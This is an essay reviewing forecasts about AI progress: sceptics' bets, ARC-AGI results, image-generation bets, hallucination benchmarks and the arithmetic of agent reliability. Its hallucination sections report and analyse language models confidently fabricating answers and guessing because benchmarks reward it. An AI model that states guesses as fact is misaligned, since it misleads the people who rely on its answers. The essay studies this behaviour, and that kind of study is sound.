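Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that OpenAI had fixed some of the examples but not the general problems. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data, he and Davis would need only a day with it to find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. Told to think step by step, GPT-3 answered that the burial would take a few hours and the birth of a new cow nine months.

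Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected Marcus to win it. Marcus would have won, since GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, still answered in 2024 as if ice cubes would stay whole in a hot frying pan.

But the forecast had very little chance of being wrong. Suppose a model answers 99% of some type of question correctly, and two critics try 300 questions in a day. They will find three failures on average, and the chance that they find at least one is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A list of failures is therefore informative only if it comes with the number of attempts and people's results on the same questions. Marcus and Davis did publish the number of attempts. Alexander put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, a difference of one and a half questions out of fifteen.

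Marcus also allowed that getting GPT-4 to fail might take three paragraphs instead of one. This is a reasonable guess, but if the prompt can keep getting longer, no improvement could prove him wrong. Alexander made a counter-forecast that is easier to disprove, giving a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, for instance by beating a ten-year-old at this kind of question.

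One reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* proposed a fairer test of Marcus's position. The reader argued that if some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark that the models keep failing.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had already built such a test in 2019. Each puzzle in his ARC test shows a few coloured grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules need only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, but each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old puzzles helps little. Chollet regards intelligence as the ability to pick up new skills efficiently. On this view, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task with enough training data, so a high score on such a task is little evidence of intelligence.

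| Version | System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | About 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | December 2024 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | Spring 2025 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Leading models at its launch | March 2026 | Under 1% |

Chollet called the o3 result a genuine breakthrough and argued that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced it. The evidence supports him. GPT-4.5, a much larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without reasoning training, scored only about 10% on the first version. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length and had also shown it many of the public practice puzzles.

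He forecast at the same time that o3 would score under 30% on the second version, even with a lot of computation, and it scored far lower. This is the best evidence for the sceptics' general reply, because a system that had nearly mastered one set of puzzles failed almost completely on a harder set of the same kind, which people could still solve.

However, AI systems stopped failing the first version after five years and the second after about eleven months. The third consists of small games without instructions, and its scoring penalises a player for using more moves than people need. Given what happened with the first two, a score from launch day is a poor guide to how long systems will keep failing the third.

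Chollet said in advance that the series would end when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, which is when he would say general intelligence has arrived. His forecast that new failures will keep appearing could therefore be proved wrong, even though releasing a new version each time AI beats the old one may look like moving the goalposts.

### A raven with a key in its mouth

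Vitor, the reader who prompted *My Bet*, was also willing to stake something on his forecast. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could not follow a description such as a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most problems of this kind. Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them might be as hard as building human-level AI.

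*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts that they bet $100 on whether AI would master such descriptions by June 2025. To win, Alexander needed an image generator to get three of five descriptions right, with ten attempts at each. One described a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.

Alexander prematurely claimed victory after three months. About two and a half years into the bet, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found that Google's image generator got everything right except the stained glass. Alexander (2025) announced in July 2025 that he had now really won.

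Vitor lost on terms he had accepted, but Alexander's original forecast of a few months was wrong too. Alexander had also imagined that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and free of these problems. OpenAI released the model in 2023 and credited its improved ability to follow descriptions largely to more detailed captions for the training images, so better data did much of what Alexander had expected size to do.

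Vitor could say that nobody has truly solved the problem, since Alexander conceded that very complex descriptions still caused trouble. But claims that a machine can't do one thing without being able to do everything have often been wrong. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter wrongly predicted that a program that could beat a chess grandmaster could also decide that it was bored with chess and preferred poetry.

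### Failing less often, and just as badly

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, accepted much more of the case for scaling than Marcus did. He agreed that the loss would keep falling and that a perfect text predictor would have most human abilities, but he doubted that models would get smarter fast enough for this to matter. By the time he published the draft that November, he no longer fully endorsed it.

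He thought larger models did the same things as small ones, only more reliably. As evidence, he noted that on most tests GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. Either the tests missed most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had added surprisingly little.

His most interesting forecast was that GPT-4 would fail less often than GPT-3, but that each failure would be just as senseless. GPT-3 had, for example, produced a Harry Potter plot in which Dumbledore dies and is later alive in the hospital. He compared this to adding up smooth waves to imitate a square one. Adding more waves shrinks the average error towards zero, but the worst error, an overshoot at each jump, only gets narrower and stays at about 9% of the jump's height.

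If language models behave like this, their error rate can keep falling while they remain permanently brittle. The forecast about GPT-4 was a safe one, and GPT-4 did still contradict itself. The general claim needs a measure of how bad an error is, which he didn't supply.

The writer janus gave a good reason to think that "only more reliable" could still be a large change. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it:

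| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model can therefore go from useless to dependable on a long task although each step improved only gradually.

The draft also predicted that models would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of it. That prediction was wrong. By the summer of 2026, AI was proving dozens of obscure theorems, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

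In *gpt-4 prediction*, written shortly before GPT-4 came out, Nostalgebraist made a more testable forecast. He expected businesses to use GPT-4 for about the same work as GPT-3, and in about the same amounts, for at least a year. He thought that nobody really knew how to use these models, and that training them on human ratings only disguised the problem. He added that, barring a few odd cases, either this forecast or OpenAI's revenue projection would come true, but not both. OpenAI had projected $1 billion for 2024 and took in about $3.7 billion, so his forecast failed the test he had chosen, although much of that revenue came from individual subscribers.

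In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions, but he made a similar misjudgement. He observed that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, but people now routinely use its successors for both.

### Forecasters who gave numbers

Like the sceptics, people with no particular case to make set their expectations too low. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions on which the best model scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. A reader of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* later cited the miss in a discussion of whether an AI would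 win gold by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google did so in July 2025.

Steinhardt and his colleagues had warned in the paper that introduced MATH that simply using bigger models and budgets would be impractical if existing trends continued. The warning was right that size alone would do little, but it was misleading because more data of the right kind helped greatly. The winning system, Google's Minerva, was built from a general language model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model solve each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%.

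Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about one benchmark, the one most closely related to brittleness. It measured whether image classifiers withstand tiny changes designed to fool them.

A set of predictions from March 2019, just after GPT-2 appeared, was more accurate about the next model's size and training data than about its abilities. The forecaster expected GPT-3 in 2020, with 100 billion to a trillion parameters and 400 gigabytes of text. OpenAI released it that year with 175 billion parameters, after filtering its main source of web text down to 570 gigabytes. The forecaster also expected GPT-3 to turn text into pictures and pictures into text at 70% of human performance, but it could do neither. OpenAI was working on images separately. People who followed computing budgets could estimate the size of the next model, but few could predict its abilities.

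AI progress is still hard to forecast. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* made ten qualitative predictions about what AI would and would not manage that year, and also forecast how long a software task it could complete. The software forecast already looked too conservative by early March. By the summer, the prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also looked too conservative, although that case was more ambiguous on a closer look.

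### When is the sceptics' reply fair?

| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lenat, 1995: statistics cannot settle who "they" are | Not met, except by the word counts of the time |
| LeCun, 2022: no text-trained model will learn that the object moves with the table | Not met |
| Vitor, 2022: image generators will not master complex descriptions by June 2025 | Not met |
| Marcus, 2022: critics will quickly find GPT-4 failing at everyday reasoning | Met |
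| Nostalgebraist, 2021: larger models will not be smart in any new way | Too vague to score |
| Nostalgebraist, before GPT-4: it will not be very useful | Not met |
| Chollet: scaling up GPT-style models will not by itself solve ARC | Still stands |

Most forecasts that AI would be unable to do a particular task were wrong, but the forecast that new failures would turn up was right. People on both sides have treated evidence about one kind of forecast as if it settled the other. Alexander's retests could show that a model no longer makes certain mistakes, but not how often it makes similar ones. Marcus's new examples showed that some mistakes remained, which could be true even if they had become less common.

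If sceptics test new examples of the same kind and find a similar failure rate, they can fairly reply that fixing the listed examples left the fault in place. The second ARC test gave them this evidence for o3. The reply cannot be refuted if they count any failure, however rare or contrived, and name no failure rate low enough to show that the fault is gone.

The other reply is that later systems added more than data. This is fair for Chollet, and for Marcus to the extent that he meant pure scaling, since feedback and reasoning training account for much of the progress after 2022. It doesn't hold for LeCun, because models trained only on text answered his question.

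Marcus can also defend his position by pointing to an exception he made. In 2022 he exempted language models that developers combine with symbolic systems, meaning programs that apply explicit rules, and in 2025 he argued that models which write and run code had vindicated this hybrid approach. He had named the exception in advance, so it is more than an excuse. But language models can explain what happens to an object on a moving table, or to a dead cow, without running any code. If every success is credited to the symbolic part and every failure blamed on the neural network, no result could count against his claim.

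Marcus's forecasts fared better against those of the most excited optimists. Three years after ChatGPT's release, he recalled in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* that some people had expected language models to bring human-level general intelligence by 2025. That forecast also failed.

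## Did fabricated answers disappear on schedule?

Mustafa Suleyman made another optimistic forecast for 2025, which was narrower and easier to check. In June 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI and before he moved to Microsoft, he wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". A hallucination, or fabricated answer, is a false statement that a language model gives as fact when it lacks the correct information. Lawyers had recently found made-up citations in briefs AI had written for them.

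In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz recounts the reactions on X. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied, "Bet?" Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked Suleyman to elaborate and point to relevant papers. Suleyman did not explain in the post what would make fabricated answers disappear. He could have been counting on more data, larger models, human feedback, or programs that look up documents before answering.

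Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as still being wrong 20% of the time, a far weaker claim than most readers would have taken from the post. The definition also needs to specify which questions the model is asked, since the same model might get 1% of questions about capital cities wrong and 40% of questions about obscure tax rules.

### Other people's dates

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave a similar date that summer. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Altman expected the problem to be much improved within a year and a half to two years, and thought people would no longer be talking about it by then. Altman said a model would have to learn when its user wants creativity and when accuracy, which suggests that he expected the improvement to come from training models to behave differently. In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable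 within a year* (2024) gave a former Google researcher's forecast in its headline. That forecast was only that the problem could be solved by then, not that it would be.

Crovitz expected models to begin to stop making things up in 2024 because companies and governments would pay only for trustworthy answers, which would lead developers to give their models access to reliable sources. He had an interest in this as co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sites to Microsoft. But NewsGuard's own audits found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Many had gained the ability to search the web, which let them answer more questions but also exposed them to more bad sources.

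By the end of 2024, Suleyman's forecasts had become more modest. In *Agents of action*, he predicted that AI would be "way smarter and more accurate" in 2025, a forecast that almost any progress would fulfil.

### Knowing and guessing

A model can give fewer false answers by knowing more or by guessing less. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures these separately. It asks difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and the model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the second measure, the hallucination rate, as

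incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This is a guessing rate, because it counts only the questions the model didn't get right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 50%. It answers 20 of the other 40 falsely and withholds an answer to the rest. Someone using it would see 80 answers, and a quarter of them would be false rather than half.

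In October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), strong models differed far more in guessing than in accuracy:

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | False, per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65 | 50% | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 5 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2 | 4% |

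(The last two columns follow from the first two, ignoring partial answers. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is worked out from its overall score.)

Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than either Gemini model but also gave several times as many false answers. GPT-6.2 Astra is a more extreme case. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) ranked it second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but reported a hallucination rate of 59%.

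A low rate is not impressive by itself, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% is impressive because the model also answered nearly half of the questions correctly.

### Where things stood at the deadline

OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from October 2024, provides an earlier measurement. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% incorrectly, and declined 1%, so by the same formula its hallucination rate was about 98%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 29% correctly but declined 35%, for a rate of about 51%. OpenAI had picked questions that its own models tended to miss, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o. But the difference in how often the two models declined is too large for that to explain much of it.

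A year later little had changed. When Artificial Analysis launched its 6,000-question test in November 2025, all but three models gave more false answers than correct ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, under 30%, and GPT-5's was more than three times as high. Gemini 3 Pro came out that month and took first place, with a hallucination rate of 88%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed its lead mainly to its accuracy. Only four of the 40 models then tested scored above zero.

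These questions are deliberately hard, so they overstate how often people get fabricated answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a test closer to ordinary use in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found major accuracy problems in 20%. Some of those answers were out of date rather than invented, so the share of fabricated ones was lower.

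Models fabricated much less when they were given the source text. The company Vectara tests whether models add anything false when they summarise a document. GPT-4 did so in about 3% of summaries in late 2023. By October 2025 the best models had reached 0.6–0.7%, according to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*. Supplying documents is therefore an effective remedy, provided that they contain the answer and are reliable. The NewsGuard audits suggest that finding such documents is often the harder part.

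Suleyman's forecast did not come true. If a fifth of answers to news questions have major errors, few people would say that hallucinations have been largely eliminated. He has a better case under the definition that Marcus reported, which allowed errors in exactly 20% of answers, and models did much better than that at summarising. But under that definition the forecast is too vague to score, because it didn't say which questions counted. Altman's forecast did not come true either, since researchers at his company were still publishing papers about the problem in September 2025.

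The linguist Emily Bender, a sceptic, told the Associated Press in 2023, "This isn't fixable." The prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* quotes her. Late in 2025 its users, betting play money, put the chance of a fix by the end of the year at 8%, and they were right to doubt that date. Bender's claim has no date or threshold. It still stands if "fixed" means that models never fabricate anything, but looks much weaker if rare fabrications are allowed.

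### The fall in 2026

The largest improvements came after the deadline. All the models below answered the original set of questions:

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | False, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | About 55 | 88% | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 55 | About 50% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | 50 | 15% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 59 | 92% | 38 |
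| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63 | 51% | 19 |

Google cut its models' false answers by about four-fifths in under a year without increasing their knowledge. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported the first drop, of 38 percentage points. After the second drop, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) noted that accuracy had fallen by five points, so some of the answers the model withheld would probably have been right.

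OpenAI's improvement did not have that drawback. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that accuracy rose by four points while the hallucination rate nearly halved. If only accuracy had changed, false answers would have fallen from 38 to 34 per hundred. They fell to 19 because the model also guessed less.

OpenAI also publishes a hallucination rate, using a different measure, but the figures are hard to rely on. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement. Early on launch day, OpenAI gave rates of 4.2% for the new model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few hours later it had changed these to 2% and 9.4%, which increased the reported improvement from threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate, and it kept changing the hallucination rate afterwards.

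The independent figures have a problem too, because scores from before and after October can't be compared. That month, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4% with no change to the model. On the new questions, OpenAI's rate has risen again, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the earlier drop isn't a reliable guide to future rates.

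### Why a model learns to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and Nachum of OpenAI and their colleagues offer a two-part explanation of fabricated answers. The first part concerns the initial training on text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. A model can learn Einstein's birthday because many documents mention it, but it can't work out a little-known person's from other facts. Because it imitates its training text, it will still produce a date in the usual form. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. Roughly, if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document is correct.

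The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, they have probably missed many more. A model trained on more text would learn some of the missing birthdays, but the text would also mention new people, many of them only once. Errors would therefore shrink slowly, much as Tesla keeps finding new hazards as its cars drive more miles.

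The second part is about what developers do next, which is to train the model further and judge it by benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

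Their remedy is to change the main benchmarks, since a few extra tests for hallucination would be outweighed. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, and at 90% it is nine.

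The penalty for wrong answers can determine which model scores higher. Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 42. With a penalty of three points, which suits a confidence threshold of 75%, Astra would have scored about 6 and Argon about 27. A student looking for quiz answers might reasonably prefer Astra, but a pharmacist checking doses should prefer Argon.

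### Is grading really to blame?

The first part of the argument, that errors are inevitable, applies only to models that have had nothing but the initial training. A program with a list of known answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate anything, so the argument doesn't imply that later training has to leave the errors in place. This limit means Kalai and colleagues largely avoid an objection that Suzuki made to earlier proofs of inevitability. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a talk from before the OpenAI paper, Suzuki argued that an error can be unavoidable in theory and still too rare to matter.

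The second part has a more serious problem. Kalai and colleagues called further reduction "an uphill battle" as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. Most of the benchmarks they examined still rewarded guessing in 2026, but Google cut Gemini's false answers by four-fifths anyway.

They could reply that the incentives had changed somewhat. AA-Omniscience was part of a prominent ranking, which is close to what they had asked for. In the ranking's October version, described by Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the total and a low hallucination rate for 5%. Though small, these weights are enough to discourage guessing on this test. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines to answer the other 40, one more correct answer would add 0.1 points to its total, and one false answer would subtract 0.125. A guess would therefore raise its expected total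 only if it were more than about 56% likely to be right. Other tests in the ranking, such as one of expert-level questions, still don't penalize wrong answers.

The spread in guessing rates among strong models is good evidence that knowledge is not the whole explanation, since the models that know most are among those that guess most. It is weaker evidence about grading, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all compete on the same public benchmarks. Those benchmarks can't by themselves explain why one company's model guesses on 4% of the questions it can't answer and another's on 59%. The companies must also have trained their models differently, perhaps because they differ in how many correct answers they are willing to lose to avoid a false one.

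## Which errors recur in these forecasts?

These forecasts cover subjects as different as axioms, road miles and fabricated answers, so a mistake that appears in forecasts about all three probably comes from how people reason about machines. This section examines seven recurring mistakes. Each has counterexamples among the same forecasts, which help show when the reasoning works.

### Inputs and thresholds

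Musk and Lenat both treated an input as if it were the outcome. Tesla's cars covered six billion miles and then ten billion, but owners still had to watch the road. Lenat's team had entered a million axioms by 1995, but people still had to type in knowledge that the system was supposed to learn by reading.

The same reasoning worked for the researchers at Baidu, who correctly forecast that far more text would bring a language model to a target level of prediction error. They had already measured how error falls as text grows, so they only had to extend the curve. Neither Musk nor Lenat offered a measured curve linking miles or axioms to the ability they promised. Baidu's curve covered only prediction error, though, and GPT-3 reached the target with much less common sense than a person has.

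Forecasters can easily move a threshold that no measurements support. Tesla raised its threshold for miles, and Minsky raised his for facts. Lenat also raised his, then lowered it to a million axioms once his team had entered that many. Thresholds should be based on evidence, but forecasters can end up adjusting them to match the builders' progress.

A measured curve helps only near the measurements, as the wildly different projections from Gopher's WinoGrande scores showed.

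Forecasters of human-level AI also often assumed, without arguing for it, that the remaining work needed no new ideas. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Some of the forecasters expected it to arrive once computers matched a figure for the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala replied that this follows only if the remaining work is "grind", meaning work that takes only effort and money.

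Some current forecasters are more open about the fact that their thresholds are guesses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their original model relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. They admit that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be, so readers can discount the threshold accordingly. They have also added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

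### Do new cases run out?

Two of these forecasts assume that a system will at some point have encountered almost everything. Lenat's team expected that each new encyclopedia article would eventually need only about 0.1 new common-sense entries, and researchers at Google thought that a billion examples would nearly exhaust many language tasks. The assumption was roughly true for Dendral's narrow job in chemistry, but it is false for birthdays, because there are always new people.

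Forecasters can test the assumption with a simple count. The rule that Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays also works for other collections. The share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be of a new type. If Cyc's staff had logged 10,000 uses of common-sense facts in articles, and 3,000 of those involved a fact that appeared only once in the log, about 30% of the common-sense facts used in the next article would have been new. Tesla could apply the rule to road hazards if its engineers could agree on what counts as a new type.

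New cases are less of a problem for a system that can work them out, as language models did with LeCun's example of an object on a table. The endless supply of new cases is therefore a good objection to forecasts that rely on coverage alone, but a weaker one to forecasts about systems that generalise.

A related error is judging a system only by its known failures. Builders of expert systems fixed each bad answer they saw, and the next odd case exposed another. Alexander's retests also covered only old cases, and o3's success on the first ARC puzzles did not carry over to the second set. But old failures can also disappear because a system has improved generally, as GPT-4's answers to reworded questions suggested. To tell general improvement from fixes to particular failures, a tester needs new examples of the same kind.

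### From a good average to a dependable system

Few forecasters said outright that a high average score meant a system was dependable, but many people acted as if it did. Regulators approved mammography software after it did well in trials, but the clinics that adopted it did not detect more cancer. Claude did well on written tests and then lost money running a shop.

The usual calculation assumes that a task has *N* necessary steps and that each succeeds independently with probability *p*, so the whole task succeeds with probability *p*^*N*. In janus's example, 99% per step gives 37% over 100 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, at 99% per step, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps. For a 99% chance of completing all 100 steps, each step has to succeed about 99.99% of the time.

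In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the same idea to time. He used data from METR, a research organisation that rates software tasks by how long a person needs to do them. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute of that human time, its success rate has a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

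By Ord's formula, the longest task an agent can complete with probability *q* is ln(*q*)/ln(0.5) times the longest it can complete half the time. For an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time, this gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the tasks METR's agents could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they could complete half the time. With a constant failure rate, they would be only about three times shorter.

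The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when it did them separately. If its errors were independent, it would complete a chain of 20 about 35% of the time, but it did so 72.7% of the time. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not check every intermediate result, but part probably reflects real competence.

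Other agents become less accurate during a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. A mistake may make the next one more likely, or hard tasks may cause more mistakes throughout. Multiplying the success rates of the steps is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular agent will perform.

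Ord changed his mind about the constant rate in 2026, concluding that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, a curve of success against task length, can't establish this. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and an agent fails 10% of the time at each step of a hard task and 1% of the time at each step of an easy one. Over all tasks, it fails at the first step 5.5% of the time. By the 21st step it has already failed at most of the hard tasks, so the failure rate among the tasks still running is only 2.2%, even though the rate within each task is constant.

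Zhao's remedy is to have an agent attempt each task several times. In 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60% of sets. An agent with a 90% average success rate might fail at any task one time in ten, in which case a second attempt would usually work, or it might always fail at one task in ten, in which case trying again would achieve nothing. METR's data suggest that much of the failure is of the second kind.

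Zhao also found some evidence that, for five leading models, the failure rate rises during a task. But this finding depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and on newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the times that people need for the tasks. Those times may also be only a loose measure of how hard a task is for AI.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* concludes that every model must fall below any reliability target if the task is long enough. The same is true of people, so the useful question is how long a task has to be before that happens. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors is left with an error rate of 0.1% and completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Better error correction could therefore make a system much more dependable without improving its first attempts.

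Some direct evidence indicates that average scores and dependability do not always improve together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that models trained to reason are generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. Larger models generally coped better with changed conditions but were often less consistent from one run to the next.

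Good average performance in tests can be enough when someone limits the cases a program handles, as the makers of the eye-disease program IDx-DR did. Its average is informative because the patients it serves resemble those in its tests.

### The right ability by the wrong method

A recurring error in these forecasts was to misjudge which methods would bring progress. Lenat expected machines to get common sense from hand-written axioms, but they got much of it from text. Moore expected speech recognition to need more structured models, but the successful networks had less structure built in. Alexander won his bet on image generators largely because of better captions, although he had expected size to be enough. Halevy and colleagues are a partial counterexample, because they correctly recommended unlabelled text but also preferred simple models.

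Choosing the wrong method can use up years of work and leaves a forecaster little basis for a date, even if the ability later arrives another way. Cyc, for example, took about 2,000 person-years. Armstrong and Sotala thought that people can estimate fairly well how long steady work, or "grind", will take, but can hardly predict when an insight will come. Cyc's plan looked like grind, since the team had to keep entering facts, but it also relied on a program that could learn by reading, which nobody knew how to build.

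Their example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that forecasters had still put the date of a proof at 2035 a week earlier.

### Present failures and permanent limits

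Sceptics often observed a real failure and predicted that it would last. Lenat made this prediction about ambiguous pronouns, LeCun about objects on tables, and Vitor about complex image descriptions.

Sceptics who limited their claims to a particular method did better. Church was right that n-grams can't connect distant words, and Chollet's claim that scaling up GPT-style models will not by itself solve ARC still stands. It is much easier to show that one method can't represent something than to show that no future method will.

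*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Dreyfus's criticism of AI and four other well-known predictions. It concludes that experts in general are overconfident.

People with no position to defend have also expected too little of AI. A group of 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, took part in a tournament in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four questions about AI's abilities, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and the superforecasters 9.7%. For gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

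The institute later asked a panel of experts about hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025. (It did so by solving five problems out of 15, so luck may have played a part.)

The same panel gave AI about a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a stronger solution followed in November, on the same day as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem.

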